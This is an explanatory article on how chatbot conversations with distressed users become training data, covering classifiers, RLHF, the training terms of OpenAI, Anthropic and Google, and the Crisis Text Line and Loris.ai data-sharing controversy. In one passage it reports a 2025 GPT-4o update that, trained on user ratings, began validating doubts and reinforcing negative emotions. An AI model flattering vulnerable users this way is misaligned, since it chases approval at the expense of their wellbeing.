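# Should conversations with distressed users become training data for AI models?

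## How does a conversation with a distressed user become training data?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude learn from text, some of which comes from their users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites a national survey in which 24% of US adults reported using chatbots for mental health. Some of them are distressed users, people whose messages show acute emotional suffering or risk, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, mania or abuse, whether or not they have a diagnosis.

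A distressed user writes to get a reply. If the company later uses the same words to improve its next model, that is secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the one the person gave it for. People disagree about whether companies should do this, and on what terms. The question is hard partly because "training on user data" covers several different operations. Following a single conversation through the system helps to distinguish them.

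### From the chat window to a labelled record

Suppose a woman named Maya opens a chatbot at 1:40 a.m. She names the firm that let her go and says her family would manage better without her. A few messages later, she writes that she wants to die. The chatbot answers warmly, asks whether she is safe and gives her a helpline number. She taps the thumbs-up and closes the app.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg, 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT before her death but kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend.

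After Maya leaves, the company still has the text of her conversation. Storing this text is called logging, and every later use starts from the log, which typically also includes the time, the account and any rating she gave.

While she was typing, an automated system may have put a safety flag on the conversation, marking it as possibly involving danger or a breach of the rules. Anthropic described its version in December 2025. A small AI model scans active conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thinking, and when it finds them, a banner appears with links to helplines. A model like this, which detects content rather than conversing, is called a safety classifier. Such scanning is fairly new. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation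 material, but not for self-harm or psychological distress.

Unlike Maya's later message, her earlier one is not easy to flag. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) explain in *AI and Suicide Prevention* that clinicians treat the feeling of being a burden as a warning sign, but that it is among the implicit signals that are harder to detect. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who used chatbots in a mental health crisis, adds that people may disguise their distress because of stigma.

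Classifiers also raise false alarms, which can far outnumber correct flags when the thing they look for is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. A classifier that caught 99% of those 500 and wrongly flagged only 1% of the other messages would flag 495 messages correctly and 9,995 wrongly, about twenty false alarms for every correct flag. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging improves precision (the share of flags that are right) but lowers recall (the share of real cases caught). Missed cases have consequences too. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covers a report on failures in the system that should warn a teenager's family.

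A flag can also create new records, so one conversation might leave behind a transcript, a flag and a safety summary. OpenAI has used these summaries since May 2026. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as short factual notes that a model writes about earlier signs of risk. ChatGPT can consult them in a later conversation. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and says it uses them only where there is a serious safety concern.

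People may also read the transcript for either of two reasons, one of which is safety. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a scheme in which an adult can name a friend or relative whom the company may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a risk. At least at times, there have been too few people to do this kind of reading. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* portrays a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

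The other reason is to improve the product, and this review happens on a larger scale. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and criticize the replies. The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. A contractor who opened Maya's conversation would be judging the chatbot's answer and could not help her.

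That judgement is a label, and labels turn a stored conversation into training material. For sensitive subjects, OpenAI writes detailed guides, called taxonomies, that describe the features of such conversations and what makes a reply good or bad. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work it reported in October 2025. Some wrote ideal answers to mental health prompts, and others rated the models' answers. OpenAI does not specify whether the prompts came from users. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so two of them would have given opposite labels to roughly a quarter of the answers.

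### How a chatbot learns

A chatbot begins as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early predictions are more or less random. After each one, the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next word slightly more likely, and it repeats this over an enormous body of text. This stage, called pre-training, produces a model that can continue almost any passage but has not been trained specifically to be helpful or to keep a frightened person from being hurt.

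Next, in fine-tuning, developers collect prompts paired with good answers and train the model to produce similar answers. Maya's message could be one of the prompts, paired with a clinician's reply instead of the one she received. Developers often score the model only on the answer, in which case the model uses her message as context but isn't trained to write it. In pre-training, by contrast, the model learns to predict all the text it is given.

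Writing ideal answers is slow, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, takes advantage of this. The chatbot produces two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, and a person picks one. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. In the usual formulation the scores have to satisfy

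P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. If A scores one point more, it is 73%, and if A scores two points more, it is 88%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behavior. The score is called the reward signal. The chatbot will tend to do more of whatever raters like, including things they like for bad reasons.

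Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now often supplement human feedback with synthetic data, which models generate from a written specification of good behaviour, although human feedback still plays a central part. For conversations about suicide, Anthropic says it uses both preferences it has collected from real people and data it generates from its own idea of Claude's character.

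Models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which is called memorization, so a model trained on Maya's words might repeat them. OpenAI states that its models do not keep copies of the text they learn from and that training only changes the parameters. That is true of how the model is built, but on the same page OpenAI also describes removing duplicate text "to reduce the risk of repeating training data".

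### Six uses of one conversation

A company that holds Maya's conversation can use it in at least six ways. All of them are secondary uses, unlike the helpline banner, which served Maya during the conversation.

1. Measurement. The company counts how often distress occurs and how its model responds. Software can do the reading. Sharma and colleagues had Claude models classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 and describe them in grouped summaries. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) sets out a similar arrangement for outside researchers, who choose the questions and receive only tallies and descriptions of clusters. OpenAI uses AI judges to look for its models' failures across millions of conversations. Counting does not change the model, though it can tell the developer what to change.

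2. Building tests. Anthropic takes real conversations about suicide and self-harm that users sent in through its feedback button, and has a newer model take over partway through, to see whether it can recover from an older model's poor replies. Test material can come from elsewhere. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions simulated long conversations, and more than 80 licensed experts helped to develop the benchmark in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

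3. Training a safety classifier. Here Maya's messages become examples with a label such as "suicidal intent: yes". The finished classifier returns a category or a score. Since it writes no sentences, it has far less opportunity than a chatbot to repeat hers.

4. General training. The text goes into improving the chatbot itself, through fine-tuning, reward modelling or pre-training. OpenAI lists information that users provide among its three main sources of training material, beside the public internet and data from partners, and lets users opt out.

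5. Using her rating as a reward signal. Maya's thumbs-up becomes evidence that the reply was good. In spring 2025 OpenAI added such ratings to the training of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The programmer Willison (2025), quoting the company's explanation, was surprised that it had not done so before. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, because the model had begun to validate doubts and reinforce negative emotions.

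6. Passing the data on, or using it for an unrelated product. OpenAI says that it does not sell personal information but may share training data with vendors and service providers who support its models. That still serves the chatbot that Maya was using. Publishing her conversation in an open dataset, or using it to build a customer service tool, would take it much further from anything she had in mind.

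These uses can overlap. A contractor's rating of the reply to Maya may be used in general training and also to determine what counts as a pass on a test. The uses still differ in who sees her words, how long they are kept and what the model learns from them, so a rule that suits counting conversations may work poorly for general training.

### How many people this concerns

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's October 2025 post. The head counts below are the post's percentages multiplied by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time and by the one billion that OpenAI reported in September 2026.

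| What the messages indicate | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People at 800 million users | People at 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

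Newspapers made the same conversion at the time, including Dawn in *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025). The last column assumes that the rates have not changed, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. OpenAI's updates in February and May 2026 gave no new rates, so the October 2025 estimates appear to be the latest.

OpenAI warns that because the events are so rare, small changes in method can shift the numbers a lot, and it expects its estimates to change as its definitions and users change. It also warns that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, and that the categories overlap, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. The suicide row is inconsistent because its share of users covers only explicit indicators, while its share of messages also includes implicit ones. Someone who wrote only what Maya wrote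 at first might be counted in the share of messages but not in the share of users.

All these figures count people whose messages matched a description, not people who are in fact suicidal or psychotic. The Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* warns that any such assessment is a weak predictor of what a person will do.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found markers of severe vulnerability, which includes acute crisis and badly impaired judgement, in about one Claude.ai conversation in 300. This category is broader than OpenAI's category of suicidal planning, and OpenAI counted people over a week rather than conversations, so the rates aren't directly comparable, though Anthropic's is about twice as high. Both results suggest that these conversations are a tiny fraction of use but involve a very large number of people.

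### Why the same record divides opinion

Maya's conversation is valuable to a developer for much the same reason that it is sensitive. Conversations like hers are scarce, and the instructive part is the beginning, where she says she has lost her job and her family would be better off without her, but has not yet mentioned dying. A classifier trained on openings like this might offer the next person a helpline several messages sooner. Saltz and Leibowicz accept that improving models at this may mean collecting data from people in crisis, or simulating it.

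But the opening also names her former employer, describes her family, and shows her in a state she may have hidden from everyone she knows. Removing her username removes none of this. Saltz and Leibowicz observe that people disclose such things without clear information about how long companies keep them, who analyses them, or whether a model will train on them. Maya bears the risk of exposure, though any benefit goes mostly to strangers. She may not know about that risk. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that ChatGPT's users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

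## What do AI companies' terms allow?

Whether a company may train on Maya's conversation depends first on its terms. The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all allow it unless she has objected, which is known as an opt-out rule. An opt-in rule would require the company to get her consent before using the conversation.

The table compares the terms for ordinary personal accounts. The ChatGPT terms come from OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) and an OpenAI help page on how it handles data in its consumer services. The Claude terms come from the privacy policy in force since July 2026, which ConductAtlas prints beside the version it replaced; Anthropic's announcement *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025); and two Anthropic help pages, *How long do you store my data?* and *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. The Gemini terms come from Google's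 *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), except for the default setting, which comes from Terms.Law (2026), an automated assessment of Google's terms.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of policy | 10 September 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 13 October 2026 |
| Default | Training on | Training on | Training on |
| How to refuse | Turn off training under "Data controls", or use a temporary chat | Turn off "Help improve Claude", or use an incognito chat | Turn off "Keep activity", or use a temporary chat |
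| Storage if the user allows training | Until the user deletes the chat | Up to 5 years, de-identified, in training systems | 18 months, which the user can change to 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Storage if the user refuses | Until the user deletes the chat; up to 30 days for temporary chats | 30 days | 72 hours |
| Who may read chats | Authorized staff and contractors, for abuse, support and legal matters, and for model improvement unless the user has opted out | A small number of staff involved in training, after removal of the user ID | Trained reviewers, including contractors; reviewed chats stay for up to 3 years |
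| Guidance on sensitive matters | Do not enter anything sensitive that you would not want reviewed or used | Be thoughtful about sharing health records | Do not enter confidential information that you would not want a reviewer to see |

In Anthropic's row on storage, de-identification means removing or altering details so that a record can't readily be linked to a person. The last row is the closest any of these companies comes to a rule about distress, and it puts the burden on the user.

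Gemini users also lose more by refusing training than ChatGPT or Claude users do. A Gemini user who turns off "Keep activity" loses the record of future chats and access to some connected apps, so anyone who wants to reread last week's conversation has to accept training. ChatGPT and Claude have separate switches for training.

Meta gives people fewer ways to refuse, at least in the United States. In November 2025 the fact-checking site PolitiFact looked into a post on X that told people to opt out by filling in a form. The form was for reporting answers that contain someone's personal information, and PolitiFact concluded that people who use Meta's chatbot cannot opt out. People in the EU can opt out. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) promised them a link to an objection form and said that the company would honour every objection. Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) disclosed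 that both people and software review exchanges with the company's AI.

Meta's terms also affect people who never use a chatbot. Meta does not train on private messages between friends unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI, and in March 2026 it amended the European post to clarify that it may train on messages shared this way. Suppose Maya had written to a friend instead, and the friend, frightened and unsure what to answer, shared her message with Meta's AI to ask for advice. Meta could then train on Maya's words because of her friend's choice.

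These defaults are the industry norm. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford (2025) compared the policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They checked each company's documents against a list of questions based mainly on California's consumer privacy law. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Four appeared to include children's chats in their training data. The researchers could assess only what the companies had written, and they found that the documents often lacked essential information.

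### Anthropic's change of default

Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) described Anthropic's approach to training on users' chats as opt-in, unlike its rivals'. On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would start training on the chats of its Free, Pro and Max users unless they declined. It said this would improve its models and strengthen safeguards against abuses such as scams. It also extended storage from 30 days to five years for users who allowed training.

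Existing Claude users got a pop-up, which Field described for The Verge in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*. It had a heading announcing updated terms and a large "Accept" button. The permission to train was below in smaller print, with a switch already set to "on". Field worried that many people would press "Accept" without noticing the switch. Users could put off the choice by pressing "Not now", but they had to make a selection by the deadline to keep using Claude. The deadline was at first 28 September, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025), and later 8 October.

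Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice, and it did ask every user, unlike companies that bury the setting in a menu. But one button accepted both the new terms and the training, unless the user switched training off. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes this as a move from opt-in to opt-out, and the contract likewise lets Anthropic train "unless you opt out". Anthropic's help pages still refer to chats that users "allow" it to use. Whether pressing "Accept" on such a screen amounts to valid consent is discussed later, and is harder to answer when the user is in crisis.

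The new rule covered resumed chats as well as new ones, which matters particularly to people who confide in a chatbot over months. Anthropic says in *Is my data used for model training?* that the data it may use includes the entire related conversation. Someone who returned to a thread begun in the spring, under the old promise, therefore seems to have brought the whole thread under the new terms.

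### The safety-flag exception

Suppose Maya switched training off the day she opened her account. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company "will" still use a conversation for model training if she gives feedback on it or if it has been "flagged for safety review". The terms list three purposes for using flagged conversations: getting better at detecting harmful content, enforcing the company's policies, and advancing its safety research.

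The exception for flagged chats predates the opt-out. In June 2024, Anthropic otherwise trained on chats only if users opted in or reported them, but it already reserved the right to train on flagged ones. It described that use more narrowly then, as detecting violations of its Usage Policy and enforcing it, "including training models for use by our Trust and Safety team". Safety research was in the contract by October 2025. The privacy policies of January and July 2026 use the slightly wider phrase "AI safety research", and the July version also added research on the societal impacts of AI to the general purposes for which Anthropic uses personal data.

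Anthropic's documents don't make clear which models may be trained on a flagged conversation. A help page saved in August 2026, *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, keeps the narrow wording and mentions models for the company's Safeguards team, which suggests safety classifiers. But Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* lists conversations flagged for violating the Usage Policy among its sources of training data, and says that any personal information from those sources may be used at each stage of training, including pre-training and the stage that makes Claude helpful. That wording would allow a flagged conversation to be used in general training.

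The contract falls between the two because it limits what the data can be used for but not what kind of model can be trained on it. Teaching Claude to reply better to suicidal people could fairly count as safety research, but it would also be general training. The kind of model matters to Maya because a chatbot is far more likely than a classifier to repeat her words.

It is also unclear whether a conversation like hers counts as flagged. In its training notice and on its page about storage, Anthropic describes the exception as covering only suspected violations of the Usage Policy. Being suicidal doesn't violate that policy, so under this wording a conversation that merely triggered the helpline banner should fall outside the exception. But on its help page about sensitive data, Anthropic says the exception applies whenever "our safety classifiers flag your conversations", and the system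 behind the banner is a safety classifier. Under either wording, the exception might cover a conversation in which someone asks about methods of suicide, since a system looking for dangerous requests could mistake the question for one.

If the wide reading is right, the opt-out stops applying when users write that they want to die. It also stops applying to many users who are in no danger, because real danger is so rare that most flags for it are false alarms.

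There is a good argument for an exception like this: a swindler who could opt out of having his chats train the fraud detector would do so. But Maya isn't trying to evade detection, so only a statistical argument applies to her. People who refuse training may write about distress differently from people who don't, perhaps more guardedly, and a classifier that never learned from them may miss their distress. That is a real problem, but it is a reason to ask such people for permission, and nothing in Anthropic's terms indicates that it asks.

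The flag also affects how long data is stored. Anthropic keeps the text of chats flagged as violations for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, so an automated guess about a person can remain on file for five years after the text it was based on is deleted.

OpenAI's help page *How your data is used to improve model performance* makes no exception for flagged conversations. The company's privacy policy does let it monitor content to prevent misuse and use personal data to prevent harm to the user or others, but doesn't specify whether that includes training a classifier on the chats of people who have opted out.

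Even with "Keep activity" off, Google uses chats, whether or not they have been flagged, to "help protect Google, our users and the public", with human reviewers where necessary. In the European section of its notice, it gives "updating safety classifiers and model filters" as an example of this protection. Google also promises in the notice not to train its AI models on these chats unless the user sends feedback. Both statements can be true only if a safety classifier is not one of "our AI models", or if updating it involves no training on chats. Google adds that no Gemini setting stops it from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

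### The feedback exception

At OpenAI and Anthropic, a thumbs-up can let the company train on a conversation even if the user has opted out. Maya had opted out, but she tapped the thumbs-up before she closed the app. It probably felt like saying thank you.

OpenAI warns that if a user who has opted out of training rates a reply, "the entire conversation associated with that feedback may be used to train our models". When a user rates a reply, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID and may train on it. If the user had refused training, the conversation would otherwise be stored for 30 days. Under Anthropic's contract, the conversation becomes part of the feedback, which the company may use "however we choose without any obligation or other payment to you".

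Google's feedback terms are broader in one respect. When a user with "Keep activity" off sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of that user's chats as context, including any files in them. Specially trained teams review the material, and Google keeps it for up to three years. A person who spent a bad day talking to Gemini about several things could send Google all of those chats by commenting on one answer.

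A thumbs-down has the same effect. This exception is particularly awkward because the button is an obvious way to report a callous or dangerous reply, and using it gives the company the conversation. Companies have a sensible reason for collecting it, since nobody can fix a reply without seeing what prompted it. Anthropic's tests of how Claude handles suicide and self-harm depend on conversations users submitted through the feedback button. But investigating a complaint doesn't require keeping the conversation for five years or training on it, and a company could ask users about each of these separately.

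Whether users learn about the exception depends on which page they read. OpenAI explains it in its help centre, and OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) says that the company uses content for improvement if training is enabled "or if you provide feedback". On OpenAI's main website, *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) tells ChatGPT users how to opt out but does not mention the exception. That page has the same title as the help article and much of the same text.

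### Changing one's mind the next morning

People rarely review their privacy settings during a crisis. They are more likely to think of it afterwards, so it matters how much of the night's conversation Maya could withdraw.

If she turns training off the next day, Anthropic promises not to use her earlier or later chats in future training. OpenAI and Google promise this only for later chats, so with them she would also have to delete the conversation.

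Deleting a chat does not always remove it. OpenAI removes a deleted chat within 30 days unless it must keep it for security or legal reasons, or has already de-identified it and disconnected it from the user's account. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, and explains that they are no longer connected to the user's account. Separating a conversation from the user's name protects their identity from contractors who read it, but also means the user can no longer have it deleted. No company offers to remove what a model has already learned. Anthropic states that a user's data will remain in training runs already under way and in models it has already trained.

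The surest protection is therefore to use a temporary or incognito chat, which all three companies keep out of training, subject to the exceptions for safety and, at Google, feedback. But a person has to foresee, before she starts typing, that the conversation will turn into one she wouldn't want to share. That may have been hard for Maya, whose conversation began with the loss of her job.

### Why a health product gets different rules

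In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate space in ChatGPT for medical questions and records, and said that it would not train its foundation models on conversations there. By default, it also does not train on data from ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for medical organizations, or from its other business products. If Maya typed the same sentences into an ordinary ChatGPT chat, the default settings would allow OpenAI to train on them.

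The explanation is partly commercial, because a hospital has lawyers and can take its business elsewhere, and people will not upload their medical records to a product that might learn from them. It is also partly practical. A company can easily apply a rule to everything inside one product, but a rule covering health information wherever it appears requires software to recognize that information. Neither reason concerns how sensitive the words are, so data from a connected step counter gets more protection than a message in which a user writes that her family would manage better without her.

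Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* comes closer to a rule about content, but it applies only to residents of Washington and of states with similar laws. It covers information about a person's conditions, symptoms and diagnoses, and lets Anthropic use that information to develop and improve services only "in an aggregated form". It overrides the general privacy policy where the two conflict. Read literally, it would cover a message from a Seattle resident who says she is suicidal, and would seem to rule out training on the text, unless Anthropic regards training itself as an aggregated use.

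But Anthropic's log of changes, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, describes the health policy as applying to users in those states "who choose to integrate third-party health applications with Claude". Under that description, the protection again depends on connecting an app. The policy's own definition is broader and covers health data that users provide directly, "including" through an app.

Recognizing distress is also less difficult in practice than it looks. These companies already run classifiers that look for it, and when a classifier is used to leave conversations out of training, a false alarm does little harm because the developer loses only one harmless example. The hypothetical classifier described earlier would remove about 10,500 of every million messages, or roughly 1% of the data. A developer might still object that it needs exactly this 1% to answer the next user like Maya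 well. That is a serious objection about whether the conversations are useful, but it doesn't bear on whether a company could set them aside.

Google already requires users to opt in before it uses audio of their conversations with Gemini Live, its voice feature, to improve its services. Written transcripts of the same conversations fall under "Keep activity", so Google can use a distressed person's words for this purpose unless she opts out.

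### What the companies do not disclose

None of these companies says in its terms whether it excludes crisis conversations, in which a distressed user may be in immediate danger, from general training. Anthropic says it uses tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data". OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training data. Neither explains whether a statement like "I want to die" counts as sensitive data or personal information. A filter built to find names, addresses and card numbers would not remove it.

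The published terms would allow these companies to train on such conversations freely, drop them, or send them only to teams that build safety classifiers, so the public cannot tell which they do. The answer might even be reassuring. A developer could have good reasons to keep raw crisis conversations away from its chatbot and use only replies that clinicians have written, and it could disclose this in a sentence.

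Anthropic does not promise to tell a distressed user when a flag on her conversation overrides her choice to opt out of training. It also does not publish how many people who opted out have had conversations used under this exception, so people outside the company cannot tell whether it affects a handful of suspected scammers or a large share of the people who told Claude they wanted to die.

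## What happened when crisis lines and therapy platforms reused their conversations?

Chatbot companies do not disclose what they do with crisis conversations, but the public has learned what a few crisis lines and therapy platforms did with theirs. The best-documented case is Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit whose volunteers have answered texts from people in crisis since 2013. In 2018 it began sharing records of those conversations with Loris.ai, a company it had founded, which went on to sell customer service software.

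### From the crisis line to customer service

Crisis Text Line answered each person's first message with an automatic link to its terms, which Politico later described as about 50 paragraphs long. The terms gave the organization broad control over the data for any purpose. But for more than a year, starting in February 2016, its web page for researchers who wanted access to the data ruled out any commercial use with the words "Never ever ever." Crisis Text Line had removed that promise by 29 July 2017. Tim Reierson, a former volunteer, traced the wording through archived pages and recounts this in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* (2024).

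Loris was founded that November, and in January 2018 it received a licence to use de-identified transcripts. Nancy Lublin was chief executive of both Loris and Crisis Text Line. Crisis Text Line announced the venture in a post titled *What is Loris.ai?*, where it named itself the majority shareholder and asked, "why sell t-shirts when you can sell the thing your organization does best?" It proposed to sell its training in difficult conversations, but did not mention in the post that Loris would also receive transcripts.

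Crisis Text Line gave Loris scrubbed conversation data, tags for the issues discussed and parts of its training materials, according to its own list, which the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction (2022) reproduces. Loris had to request each batch. Before sharing anything, Crisis Text Line ran software that removed names, addresses, cities, phone numbers and social media handles.

Lublin had presented Loris as a way to teach employees to handle hard conversations at work. Soon after the company started, in late 2018, it switched to customer service software, a former employee told Mashable. The next year it was building a browser extension that analysed the emotional tone of customers' messages and suggested replies. Crisis Text Line says Loris last accessed its data in early 2020, so Loris seems to have had access for about a year after the switch.

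Politico reported on the arrangement on 28 January 2022. Crisis Text Line at first defended it in *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*, citing its scrubbing of the data and two outside endorsements. One came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that had once called the organization a model steward of personal data. EPIC replied that its praise was for data sharing for academic research and that Crisis Text Line had never mentioned Loris, in a statement reprinted in EPIC's *The Verge: Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022). It also argued that commercial use of such messages crossed an ethical line however thoroughly they were scrubbed.

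Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, then wrote to both organizations demanding that they stop. Crisis Text Line announced the end of the arrangement on 31 January, three days after Politico's story, as Popular Science reported in *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*. In March, Carr asked the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate how Crisis Text Line obtained consent.

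It is less clear what happened to the data and to anything Loris had built with it. Crisis Text Line said in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had asked Loris to delete the data. Three years later, its chief executive wrote that it had "required" Loris to return or delete the data, but did not say whether Loris had complied. The organization did not mention models in either statement.

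Loris gave conflicting accounts of whether it had any models trained on texters' messages. BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* quotes its August 2021 claim that intelligence from "nearly 200 million messages" was at the core of its AI. That number probably describes Crisis Text Line's whole archive, which the charity put at over 200 million messages a few months later, rather than the batches Loris received. After the scandal, Loris told Mashable that it had developed its software using only the counsellors' techniques and word choices, not texters' language. The former employee agreed that the crisis data had been of little use. If Loris's later account is true, there may have been no model of texters' messages to delete, but the volunteer counsellors' words had still gone into a commercial product.

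Mashable, citing Politico, reported that Loris had paid the charity only about $21,000 over four years, all of it for office space. Loris had not yet produced any revenue to share.

### How the board came to approve it

danah boyd, a technology scholar who writes her name in lower case, had been on Crisis Text Line's board from the beginning and voted for Loris. boyd (2022), in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, tells how the board got there through a series of smaller decisions, each of which made the next one easier.

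Crisis Text Line had to store texts so that one counsellor could take over from another. The board then let staff use the stored texts to train new counsellors without asking the texters, and boyd thought it would have been unethical not to. The next use was triage. When more people text than the volunteers can answer, software scans the opening messages and moves the people in most physical danger to the front of the queue. Crisis Text Line says this software is 86% effective at identifying texters at imminent risk, but does not say how many other texters it wrongly moves ahead.

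Researchers then asked for access. boyd had usually opposed research on private data held by companies, and she knew that texters were not agreeing to be studied, whatever the terms allowed. She accepted the research provided that each project could help the service or the wider field of mental health.

By the time Lublin proposed Loris, the charity was short of money and had turned down insurers and others who wanted to buy its data. Volunteers kept telling the board that their training helped them at work and at home. The agreement with Loris copied the one with researchers: scrubbed data, controlled access, and use only for building training that would improve mental health more broadly. Some directors saw Loris as a source of income. boyd hoped that if more people learned to handle a crisis, fewer would need a crisis line.

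The reasoning boyd gives is strongest for the early steps in reusing conversations. A texter whose conversation improves the triage software helps the next texter, which boyd describes as paying it forward. With Loris, that connection depended on several hopes about workplaces, and it disappeared once the company was helping shops answer complaints.

The agreement limited what the data could be used for, but nobody was well placed to enforce the limit. Lublin was running both organizations when Loris changed its product. When Loris later asked Lublin to leave its board, Crisis Text Line chose not to send a replacement. In June 2020, after employees raised serious complaints about the organization, boyd became chair and chose to address those complaints before the contract. The board froze the agreement and planned to reconsider it in 2022.

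boyd now says she would vote against Loris. She has not withdrawn her support for using the conversations in training, triage and research, though she does reject the idea that texters consented to any of it by receiving a link. "A ToS is not consent," she writes, referring to terms of service.

### The dispute in the medical journal

Crisis Text Line's other endorsement in January 2022 was a paper in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. *Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships* (Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues, 2019) described an 18-month pilot in which the charity gave researchers access to de-identified conversations, and offered the pilot's methods as a guide for technology companies. Applicants needed approval from an institutional review board, which checks the ethics of research on people. A second committee, convened by Crisis Text Line, reviewed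 their proposals. A medical informatics yearbook selected the paper as one of the best of 2019.

Reierson posted an open letter about the paper in November 2021, about two months before Politico's story, but the journal's editors did not see it until February 2022. They invited him to submit a shorter version, which appeared in December 2024. He objected to the paper's claim that texters received a link to "easy-to-understand" terms before every conversation. He argued that people in an active crisis are unlikely to read such terms, and that some of them are children, whom research rules protect more strictly. He also argued that the volunteers were research subjects, since they wrote half of each conversation. Finally, he suggested that Crisis Text Line's change of position on commercial use may have misled the review boards that researchers asked to waive consent.

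His second complaint was that the paper had not declared all of its authors' ties to Crisis Text Line. It identified two of the 13 as staff, but Reierson counted ten others with ties to the charity: another staff member, two members of its clinical advisory board and seven members of its data ethics committee. The paper also did not mention Loris, although it discussed a proposal for a separate company to share data for research and reported that the charity had decided against it.

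Dena Trujillo, by then Crisis Text Line's chief executive, points out in *Response From Crisis Text Line to “Commentary on ‘Protecting User Privacy’”* (2025) that Loris did not exist during the pilot and that none of the paper's authors sat on its advisory board. She adds that the charity made no money from sharing data and never sold information that could identify anyone. Volunteers had accepted a general policy that disclosed research, and texters can have their records deleted by sending DELETE. Trujillo discloses that she once worked for an investor in Loris, though she never held a stake in it.

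Pisani (2025) replied for the paper's authors that the author list and acknowledgements had made their collaboration with the charity transparent. The journal nevertheless published a *Correction* (2024) setting out the ties Reierson had listed. It found no attempt to deceive, but noted that its rules had required authors to declare non-financial interests since 2017. *Data sharing ethics at Crisis Text Line* (levon003, 2025) quotes this passage.

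Gunther Eysenbach, the journal's editor and the founder and part-owner of its publisher, closed the exchange with *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (2025). He grants that a link to terms does not necessarily amount to informed consent and that in all likelihood nobody reads them. But he argues that researchers may usually study de-identified data without consent if a review board has weighed the risk. He saw no grounds for retracting the original paper, because it concerned noncommercial sharing and the dispute over Loris was separate.

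Reierson established that the charity had promised never to allow commercial use and then allowed it, and that most of the paper's authors had undeclared links to the charity. Trujillo's dates are correct and show that the pilot itself did not supply Loris. But they do not explain why the paper didn't mention Loris, which had been operating for months when the paper was submitted. Eysenbach is mistaken in saying that the events that tainted the paper happened after publication. The paper came out in January 2019, a year after Loris received its licence, though the publicity came later.

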